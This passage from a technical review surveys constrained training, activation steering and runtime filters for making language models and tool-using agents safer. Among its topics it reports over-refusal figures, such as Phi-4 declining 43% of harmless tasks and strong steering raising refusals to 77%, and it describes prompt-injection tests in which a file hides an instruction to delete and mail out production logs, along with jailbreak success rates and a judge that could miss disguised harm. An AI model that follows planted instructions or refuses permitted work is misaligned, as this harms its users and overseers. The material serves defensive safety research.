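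$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

This is the same constrained MDP, with the whole answer as one action. The KL term keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because learned scores become unreliable on text unlike their training data.

The cost model learns from comparisons between answers. If two answers' costs differ by 2, it predicts that annotators would call the one with the higher cost more harmful 88% of the time. A margin in metres is zero at the point of failure, but comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so somebody still has to decide which cost counts as failure.

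Safe RLHF limits an average, so it can hide a bad tail. Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit with a comparison of whole distributions, which they call Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. They line up the costs of the new model's answers and the reference model's answers from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of answers stay below, the constraint is

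$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)_+ \, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights $w$ set how much each rank counts. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, and putting all the weight on the worst answers gives a CVaR version.

The subscript $+$ means that the constraint counts only improvements. Suppose the new model lowers the cost of the safest three quarters of answers by 20 and raises the cost of the worst quarter by 20. With equal weights, the left side is 15, which satisfies Chittepu and colleagues' limit of 10 even though the tail is much worse. Their guarantee of lower risk holds only if the deterioration vanishes, which they say typically happens as training converges. With CVaR weights, the constraint would reject this model, because those weights cover only the tail.

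They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers with human judgements of harm and helpfulness. They repeated each method three times:

| Training | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% |

The CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF, a higher average cost, and less helpful answers. Designers choose CVaR to make this trade-off. But the same cost model that supplied the training signal also measured these costs. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare answers to HarmBench, a separate set of hostile prompts. It rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with ties in the rest. Those rates varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so the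 advantage may not exist. Two gentler weightings of the tail did somewhat better, with less harmful answers in 28% to 30% of comparisons and more harmful ones in about 20%.

### Training on the worst cases

A simpler way to address the worst outcomes is to train only on the cases that went badly. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. The models' task is to continue the opening of a film review as positively as possible, or to complete an internet comment without toxicity. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples. It uses every completion at first, then gradually discards the better ones until only the worst fraction remains. Greenberg and colleagues proposed this gradual schedule to keep CVaR training from ignoring successes.

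GPT-2's completions of the film reviews with the most negative openings scored −2.6 for sentiment before training, −1.2 after ordinary RLHF and −0.4 after the risk-averse version. The last two figures are averages of three runs that varied by around half a point, so the gap between them is suggestive at best. The gains on toxicity were smaller but well outside the variation between runs. Chaudhary and colleagues report that the risk-averse version did better than RLHF over all prompts as well as on the worst ones. Its completions were slightly less fluent, and the loss of fluency grew as they made training more risk-averse.

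"Worst" here means the worst prompts. A model could handle every nasty prompt decently on average and still, once in a thousand tries, answer an ordinary one with something terrible. Liu and colleagues go after that case by computing CVaR separately for each prompt, over the different answers the model might give to it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x, Y)\big)\big]$$

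$Y$ is a random answer and $G$ is its reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The outer average is over $\alpha$ because Liu and colleagues train one model for many risk levels. The model receives $\alpha$ as an input that adjusts some of its attention weights, so the operator can choose the level of caution when using the model.

Their main results are for Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards. They compare it with models that the method of Chaudhary and colleagues trained at one fixed risk level. The harm score below is the negative of a public cost model's output, and the review score is the probability that a completion is positive, so higher is better in every column:

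| Training | Harm score, worst 20% | Harm score, worst 80% | Review score, worst 20% | Review score, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| On the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the tail greatly improved results in the tail. On the harm task, it did not worsen the broader average, which suggests that near-average training had missed easy gains in the tail. On reviews, the cautious model scored 0.10 worse across the worst 80%, but scores varied by about 0.25 between the five runs, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

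The adjustable model did about as well as models trained separately for each level. When Liu and colleagues asked a different language model to judge safety on the harm task, it chose the separate models slightly more often, in 53% to 56% of comparisons. They report similar performance on two larger models, up to Llama-3.1-8B. They also point out that the caution setting can be lowered, and recommend that deployers restrict its range and log the settings. There is no accepted procedure for choosing $\alpha$.

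### Keeping safe answers likely

Fine-tuning can undo safety training. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model may receive a dataset with harmful examples mixed into it, and even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Entesari and Fazlyab try to prevent this with the chance constraint and the barrier on training described earlier. They measure harm through a set of 5,000 prompts with known safe answers. For each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ they track how much less likely the answer has become since fine-tuning began:

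$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A $\Delta_i$ of 0.1 means that the model has become about 10% less likely to give that exact answer. The aim is for no more than 5% of safe answers to fall further than that. In place of the exponential described earlier, Entesari and Fazlyab bound the count of violations with a ramp:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big\{1 + 10\,(\Delta_i - 0.1),\; 0\big\} - 0.05 \;\le\; 0$$

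With these settings the expression in the braces simplifies to $10\Delta_i$, so the constraint requires the average fall to stay below 0.005, counting every answer that became more likely as zero. This is enough to meet the 5% target, because if 5% of answers fell by 0.1, the average would already reach 0.005. The experiments therefore limit an average after all, though a strict one, since gains on easy prompts can't offset losses on hard ones. Each answer that has become less likely gets the same weight in the gradient, however far it has fallen.

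The barrier then corrects each training step. Let $L$ be the loss on the customer's task, $\eta$ the step size and $d$ the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning uses $d = -\nabla L$. The corrected direction is

$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{g/\eta - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\right\}$$

Every $\Delta_i$ is zero at the start, so $g$ is −0.05 and training begins inside the limit. If the next task step would raise $g$ to 0.03, the correction removes just enough of the step to leave $g$ at 0. Entesari and Fazlyab set the barrier's rate to $1/\eta$, which lets one step use all the remaining slack, as the walker's barrier does with $\rho = 0$.

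The experiments tested the method on three models and three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each model was first trained on the safe answers, then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. A classifier then scored the model's answers to 700 new harmful prompts and flagged any whose probability of harm exceeded 0.4.

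SafeLoRA, one of the rival methods, corrects the model after unmodified fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in these experiments changed only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. SafeLoRA projects the adapter's changes in selected layers onto directions associated with safety training, without using any new data. Unlike a post hoc check, it changes the policy.

| Model and method | Harmful answers, SST-2 | Harmful answers, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
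|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, before fine-tuning | 54.6% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.0% | 68.1% | 30.0% |
| Chance constraint | 53.9% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 53.1% | 50.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 78.6% | 78.6% | 17.5% |
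| Plain fine-tuning | 91.0% | 89.4% | 35.5% |
| Chance constraint | 77.6% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 79.4% | 77.8% | 17.3% |

As intended, the constraint kept harm close to its level before fine-tuning on every model, even though half the data tended to increase it. On SST-2, the constraint lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by less than two points.

SafeLoRA kept harm about as low as the chance constraint did, and slightly lower on the larger Qwen model. On mathematics, it seems to have done this largely by undoing the fine-tuning, since accuracy ended near or below its level before fine-tuning. The chance constraint has a fairly clear advantage in mathematical accuracy on the smaller Qwen model and on Llama. On the larger Qwen model, the advantage is 7 points, but the constrained runs varied by 9 points.

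The constraint also lowered accuracy on the mathematics task. When 5% of the data was harmful, the smaller Qwen model trained with the constraint reached 39.5% accuracy and gave 38.6% harmful answers. With SafeGrad, a training method that removes conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient, it reached 62.3% accuracy and gave 41.5% harmful answers. A developer willing to accept about three more points of harm for about 23 more points of accuracy would choose SafeGrad. The choice is harder when half the data is harmful, because SafeGrad's rate of harmful answers rose to 49.5%.

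Entesari and Fazlyab also enforced the same constraint with a multiplier, the standard method for cost limits, instead of the barrier. On the smaller Qwen model, the barrier led to less harm than the multiplier on mathematics (30% against 38%) and news (32% against 35%), and about the same on film reviews. The barrier doubles the time each training step takes.

### What the constraint preserves

The constraint allows at most 5% of the recorded safe answers to become less likely, whereas the 34% is the share of answers to new prompts that the classifier flagged as harmful. Meeting the constraint keeps the rate of harmful answers near its starting value, even if that value is high. On Llama, the initial training on safe answers had raised the rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, so the constraint preserved a model that answered most harmful prompts harmfully.

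The harm probabilities of the worst answers barely changed either. On SST-2 with the smaller Qwen model, the worst 1% of prompts led to answers with a harm probability of at least 0.95, compared with 0.96 before fine-tuning and 0.99 after plain fine-tuning.

Combining the constraint with Antibody, a rival defence that also changes the initial safety training, gave a more worrying result. Antibody's first stage reduced the smaller Qwen model's harmful answers to 20.4%. Entesari and Fazlyab then fine-tuned that model under their constraint, with the same settings as before, and harmful answers rose to between 35% and 38%, depending on the task. Only the separate test on new prompts could detect this rise. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the likelihood of the recorded answers doesn't fully capture the safety that Antibody had added, and that a safer starting model probably needs a tighter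 limit. Antibody's own second stage did better than the constraint on reviews and news, with 27% and 24% harmful answers, but much worse on mathematics, with 52%.

### Steering the activations

Several groups leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust its activations while it writes. At each token, every layer of the model produces a vector of activations, often with thousands of entries. A classifier can learn which vectors tend to accompany harmful answers, and the system can shift a vector that falls on the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. This works like a runtime filter, except that it corrects the computation behind an action and leaves the model to choose the action. The formula for the smallest safe correction applies to activations because they are vectors, but it doesn't apply to shell commands.

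In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn a safe region with flat sides, called a safety polytope. Each side is a linear rule of the form $\phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k$, where $f$ is a set of features computed from the activations. Training needs only whole texts labelled safe or unsafe. After training, different sides responded to different kinds of harm. If an activation vector breaks a rule during use, the system searches for the nearest vector that obeys all the rules, taking a few gradient steps for each token.

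*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, *BarrierSteer*, that replaces the polytope's flat sides with small neural networks and uses each network as a barrier function $b$. It treats the change in activations from one token to the next as a velocity. If that velocity would lower $b$ too fast, the method applies the same closed-form correction as for the robot near the wall. On a small model, this took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for the polytope's search.

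Tran and colleagues attacked four models with nine published methods for tricking a model into harmful answers. They had used the same nine methods to produce training data, with different harmful requests. A tenth attack, absent from training, adapts itself to the defended model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Nine attacks: no defence | Polytope | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | Polytope | BarrierSteer |
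|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

BarrierSteer was close to perfect against familiar attacks. Its performance against the adaptive attack ranged from excellent on Llama2 to poor on Gemma, where results also varied by 23 points between runs. The polytope gave almost no protection there.

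Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, making the steering a hundred times stronger cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 29%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Even at the normal strength, this model's accuracy in grade-school mathematics was 13%, compared with 25% without steering. The other three models lost at most two points.

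Barriers can be combined. Tran and colleagues trained 14 of them separately, one for each category of harm in another dataset. A single barrier cut harmful answers from 23% to 5% on average across all the categories, and the 14 together cut them to 0.9%.

They state that the method gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the text. Their theorem covers a single correction at one layer. The correction moves the activations towards the learned safe region, or keeps them there, provided that they change locally as a linear approximation predicts. The theorem doesn't cover what happens next, when the remaining layers process the corrected vector and the model picks a token, which affects the next activations. It also takes the learned boundary as given, so if the classifier is wrong about some region, the system can steer into that region while satisfying every condition of the proof.

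### Looking ahead within a sentence

A classifier that judges only the current activations has the same weakness as any plain margin. The text so far may be harmless even when the sentence is heading for an insult, like the car ten metres from the wall. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the safety value function to this problem. Their margin is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier trained on tweets, that the text is offensive. They assume that the model always picks its most likely next token, which makes the rest of a sentence predictable. They then train a network to predict the lowest margin the rest of the text will reach, using the discounted Bellman equation from robotics. The predicted value applies to the model without steering.

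On Llama2-7B, the network flagged 98% of the completions that turned out offensive and passed 75% of the rest. Karnik and Bansal measured a 14% rate of offensive completions on BeaverTails prompts, and at that rate about three in five alarms would be false. A simpler network, trained only on whether the finished text was offensive, passed 84% of the harmless completions and flagged 96% of the offensive ones, but it usually raised the alarm later. On gpt-oss-20b, the largest model in any of these experiments, it raised the alarm at about the 29th token, compared with the 12th for the network that looks ahead.

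When the predicted margin falls too low, the system tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the best predicted value. On prompts that had led to offensive text, this made 85% of completions inoffensive for Qwen2-1.5B and 54% for Falcon-7B. With the polytope, the figures were 12% and 30%. Karnik and Bansal ran the comparison themselves.

The steered text was less closely related to the prompt on all five models. In one of Karnik and Bansal's examples, Llama2 was completing a question about how the reader would feel in somebody else's place, and was about to describe a violent crime. After steering, the text became a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which the classifier counts as a success.

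### A judgement about text

All of these experiments measure outcomes by judging a model's written answers, and the judge is usually another language model or classifier. Karnik and Bansal measure success with the same classifier that defined their margin, and Chittepu and colleagues report their main safety figures from the cost model they trained against. A model that had learned to write harmful answers that the judge misses would look safe on both measures. The checks with a separate judge gave smaller differences, as with GPT-4o-mini on HarmBench.

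The figures also depend heavily on the judge and the questions. Entesari and Fazlyab's classifier flagged 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers before they trained it. Angell and colleagues used different questions and a different judge, and found the model's most likely answer harmful for 1.6% of questions. Results within one paper can be used to rank methods, but neither percentage estimates how often the model would harm somebody.

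Judging a chat model's text at least comes close to judging whether the model is safe, because it produces only text and a person has to act on the answer before it can cause damage. An agent's commands take effect directly, and the same text can be harmless in one case and destructive in another, as in OpenAI's "clean the folder" example.

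## Experiments on language agents in simulated tasks

Researchers can judge an agent by its effects instead of its wording only in a world where its commands do something. Pandya and colleagues used simulations of driving and shopping to train and test ReGuard, their guard for language agents. They trained ReGuard, a language model with one billion parameters, on the discounted safety equation from robotics, with margins that depend only on what happens in the simulated world.

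### A guard trained on outcomes

In the driving task, a car moves at constant speed towards the end of a track with two obstacles. Every half second the model reads a description of the scene, including the distance and angle to each obstacle, and answers with a letter for left, straight or right. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or track edge. Training also rewards reaching the end of the track, so ReGuard can drive the car by itself:

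| Driver | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network given exact coordinates | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to match that network's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard and the driver trained on judgements began as the same small language model. The judge had to assess whether each proposed action would keep the car safe, and language models were poor at this. The judged driver also trained for less time and with a different algorithm. But the driver that learned to match the coordinate network trained in the same way as the judged driver and did slightly better than ReGuard, so the quality of the training signal probably explains most of the gap between ReGuard and the judged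 driver. The GPT-5 result comes from a 2025 model with its reasoning turned almost off, so it is weak evidence about current models.

ReGuard is much worse at identifying unrecoverable actions than recoverable ones. It approved 99% of the proposed actions after which its own fallback could still save the car, but it also approved 44% of those after which the fallback could not. The version of the safety equation used here, which includes a target, is conservative if solved exactly, so the mistaken approvals probably come from errors in the learned network.

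In the shopping task, the cart holds up to ten items and the agent can remove at most five before checkout. The margin is a $50 budget minus the cart total. An agent that uses its removals on cheap items can reach a point where no remaining choice will get the total under $50. ReGuard finished under budget from seven of eight starting carts. Without training for the task, GPT-4o did equally well, and three Llama models each succeeded from four or five carts. With so few carts, the Llama models' lower scores could be due to chance.

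These figures describe ReGuard acting alone. Pandya and colleagues also had it guard Llama agents of different sizes in the driving task, where it took over only when it predicted a failure. Every agent succeeded more often with ReGuard than with the other practical guards. One of those guards was a monitor trained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. Crashes were rarest when this monitor ended the drive whenever it predicted one, but the agents reached the end no more often than they did unguarded. Pairing the monitor with the fallback that had completed 82% of its solo drives hardly helped, because the alarm came too late for the fallback to avoid a crash.

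Only the guard is trained with the margin, so the agent keeps proposing the same unsafe actions. The agent's safety therefore depends on a guard that misses 44% of the points of no return.

In a variation on the driving task, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver. With its advice, safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64%, and it intervened at 62% of steps. When the researchers told the driver to do the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, ReGuard's advice raised safe arrivals from 26% to 42%, but 57% of drives still failed.

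### A certificate built from logs

Training ReGuard took 66 hours in a driving simulator and 150 hours in a shopping simulator. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a runtime filter from ordinary activity logs without any training.

Baheri and Wei model a language agent as a robust Markov decision process (MDP). An agent's full text history almost never repeats, so engineers reduce it to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write permission, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether it has already run a destructive command. The same state can then appear thousands of times in the logs. They also group actions into types of tool call, one of which stops the agent and hands control to a person.

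The filter is a list $\mathcal{D}(s)$ of the actions it permits in each state. Its certificate is an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps:

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{D}(s)} \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{C}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

Here $\bar V$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the agent has stopped, and $\mathcal{C}(s,a)$ contains the probabilities consistent with the logs. The calculation assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action and that the environment responds in the worst plausible way. Because the bound holds for the worst agent, it holds for every agent, so a developer can replace the language model without redoing the calculation.

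The set $\mathcal{C}(s,a)$ limits the total absolute change from the observed frequencies to

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{(2^m - 2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $m$ the number of possible outcomes, $R$ the number of state-action pairs to estimate, and $\delta$ the permitted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 4,000 observations, two outcomes, 100 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.064. An action that never caused harm in 4,000 trials could then still have a 3.2% chance of causing it. If the agent could repeat the action ten times, the bound would be 28%, and a filter with a 5% risk budget would have to forbid it.

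The engineers also list the possible outcomes of each tool call to keep this caution from applying everywhere. The calculation then excludes outcomes such as wiping the disk by reading a file. The walker's designer had to add the same kind of knowledge about how far a slip can move the walker. If the list omits a possible outcome, the guarantee fails.

Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a small simulated file system. One way to cause harm was to take write permission in the production directory before getting confirmation, then write or delete. They collected 4,000 episodes from a careful scripted agent that never did anything like this. One filter treated the frequencies observed in those episodes as exact. It certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversary caused harm every time. The robust filter forbade about 4% of state-action pairs, and the adversary never succeeded.

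They then put three Qwen2.5 models behind the same filter, with 150 episodes each. In 39 of these, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. These are the results at the least random setting:

| Model | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
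| 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 7B model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacks, and the filter blocked every deletion. The 3B model improved because the filter let it try again. It tended to take write permission too early, and when the filter blocked that step, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. This works for shell commands even though they have no "nearest safe action", because the model supplies the replacement.

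The guarantee holds only if stopping is always safe, which is true for this file system but not for a car at speed. The yes-or-no facts must also capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. If omitted history can shift the probabilities by a total of $\eta$, the bound over $T$ steps can rise by $T\eta/2$. With ten steps, an $\eta$ of 0.01 could use up the whole 5% budget. Baheri and Wei's statistical test found no dependence on omitted history in the file system, and it detected such dependence when they removed the fact recording confirmation. They acknowledge that passing the test can't prove the list of facts is complete. For an agent with a real shell, writing that list could take most of the effort.

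### Training the agent itself

Sha, Tian and colleagues changed the agent's own policy in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They sorted user requests into harmless, malicious and sensitive, and built a sandbox that simulates the tools. The agent earns reward for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones, and asking before acting on sensitive ones. When it asks, the sandbox answers yes or no at random, and the agent must follow the answer. A similar rule covers tools whose output contains hidden instructions. The safety reward is all or nothing, so the training does not use a margin objective.

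The public benchmarks below contain tasks from outside the training data. Agent SafetyBench tests risky requests, InjecAgent tests attacks hidden in tool output, and BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, measures ordinary skill with tools:

| Model and training | Agent SafetyBench (higher is safer) | InjecAgent (lower is safer) | BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 15.3 | 36.8 | 95.3 |
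| 7B, user and tool threats | 50.1 | 28.3 | 91.3 |
| 14B, none | 31.9 | 12.4 | 95.5 |
| 14B, user threats only | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68.5 |
| 14B, user and tool threats | 43.5 | 3.0 | 67.3 |

Training on both kinds of threat made both models safer on both safety benchmarks, but the larger model lost 28 points of accuracy on ordinary tasks. Training the larger model on user threats alone made it four times as vulnerable to hidden instructions, which that training did not cover. The models trained on both threats scored above 99% on malicious requests that Sha and colleagues generated themselves, but only 50.1 and 43.5 on Agent SafetyBench, so they may have learned to recognise that particular style of request.

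Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, designed a reward that can distinguish a near miss from a careful run. MOSAIC, their method, gives the agent an optional safety check before each action and a tool for refusing. The agent attempts each training task four times, and a language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt's reward rises with the number of comparisons it wins, so an attempt in which the agent follows a hidden instruction and backs out at the last moment can score lower than one in which it refuses at once. The comparisons rank the attempts but don't measure how much safer one is than another.

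They trained three models on one benchmark and tested them on others with different tools:

| Model | Harm score, malicious tasks | Hidden attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |

Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks in one benchmark. Training cut that to 19% but made the model less safe on both safety measures. The judge rewards whatever it rates as more appropriate overall, and the objective doesn't keep harm below a limit while usefulness improves.

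Comparing attempts in pairs seemed to help. Qwen2.5-7B had a harm score of 0.09 when Agarwal and colleagues trained it this way, and 0.14 when they trained it with a separate score for each attempt. But part of MOSAIC's benefit may not need training. Giving GPT-4o the same safety check and refusal tool, without changing its weights, cut its harm score from 0.31 to 0.07.

Ordinary supervised training can also teach an agent caution, although the caution may not fully transfer to new tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool is labelled as reading, writing or destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone. The labels let a program check whether the agent got confirmation before each destructive call. Training on correct examples raised Qwen3-4B's task success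 from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly, because the model had tied it to the names of particular tools. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

None of these methods puts an explicit limit on harm. *SafeDojo* (2026) sets one for robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions. It estimates reward and safety cost in a learned simulation, and increases the penalty on safety cost whenever the average exceeds a budget. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) points out that constrained training of this kind usually assumes somebody can supply the constraint as a cost, label, preference or observation.

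### When nobody can list the failures

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the list of agent risks in their survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, as illustrative rather than complete, because new risks are likely to emerge as agents and tools change. One response is to penalise an agent for closing off options, without specifying which options matter.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, does this by counting states the agent can no longer reach:

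$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\{R(s_\varnothing, x) - R(s, x),\; 0\}$$

Here $s$ is the state after the action, $s_\varnothing$ is the state that would have followed from doing nothing, and $R(s,x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, from 0 to 1. Suppose a folder holds four files that the agent can freely move in and out of the bin, giving 16 reachable states. Permanently deleting one file leaves eight, so the penalty is 1/2. Moving a file to the bin incurs almost no penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains that comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids penalizing inaction or penalizing the agent repeatedly for one deletion.

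The penalty doesn't require a list of failures, but it also doesn't depend on what the files contain, so deleting a temporary file carries the same penalty as deleting a thesis. A second permanent deletion would also carry a penalty of only 1/4, because fewer states remain to lose.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the reward as

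$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could still get on goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Say there are five goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Deleting a file that one goal depends on reduces that goal's value to zero, for a penalty of $0.2\lambda$. Gaining administrator access might raise every value by 1, and this also costs $0.1\lambda$, because the formula counts increases as well as losses. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried the method in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent can easily wreck patterns that have nothing to do with its task. They reported that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to do its task while avoiding many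 side effects.

Both penalties protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. An agent that mails a customer list to a stranger keeps all its options, but the customers suffer irreversible harm. The formulas also need values that nobody can compute for a real computer, where the agent sees only part of the state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility preservation to partly observed settings, but only theoretically.

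Tests on language agents have used simpler substitutes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for with some loss, and those with no remedy. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) turn a similar classification into a runtime filter. For each tool, a person specifies in advance how another call could undo its effect and how much would be lost. The filter looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action, and scores the sequence by its weakest step. An exact inverse can score 1, while a cancellation that loses 30% of the value scores at most 0.7. The filter blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

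They tested it on six models doing simulated customer service. Here are four of them, with the average task reward before and after adding the filter:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

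The filter raised reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. It tended to help weak agents with airline bookings, where blocking a call may often have prevented a mistake. It hurt the two strongest agents most in retail, probably because customers often want something irreversible and the score doesn't account for whether they asked for it. Kang and colleagues warn that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevented.

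Overman and Bayati keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with ratings from weaker models. In text adventure games with moral choices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions for usefulness, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them for things such as harm and honesty. The system picks the action with the best usefulness score after subtracting $\lambda$ times the total difference between its ratings and those of the least harmful option. After each step it updates

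$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

where $\ell$ counts avoidable violations and $\alpha$ is the rate the operator will accept. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, this gave:

| Accepted rate | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |

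The update works like the Lagrangian multiplier for cost limits and has the same drawback. At an accepted violation rate of 5%, one violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps cancel the increase. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. The method also needs something to report each violation after the fact, which requires the definition of failure that penalties for lost options were supposed to avoid.

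### What the simulations provided

The experiments differed in how they met the three requirements of a margin objective, and some did without one of them:

| Experiment | Definition of failure | Distance from failure | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | Crash, or cart over budget | Metres or dollars | Simulator |
| Certificate from logs | Engineers' list of unsafe states | Calculated probability | Not needed |
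| Reward by type of request | Labels on requests and tools | None | Sandbox |
| MOSAIC | A language model's judgement | Ranking of attempts | Simulated tools |
| EffectWorld | Declared effects of each tool | None | Simulated office |
| POLAR | No adequate way to undo the action | Score based on a person's annotations | Not needed |
| Ratings in text games | A language model's count of violations | Difference in ratings | Game |

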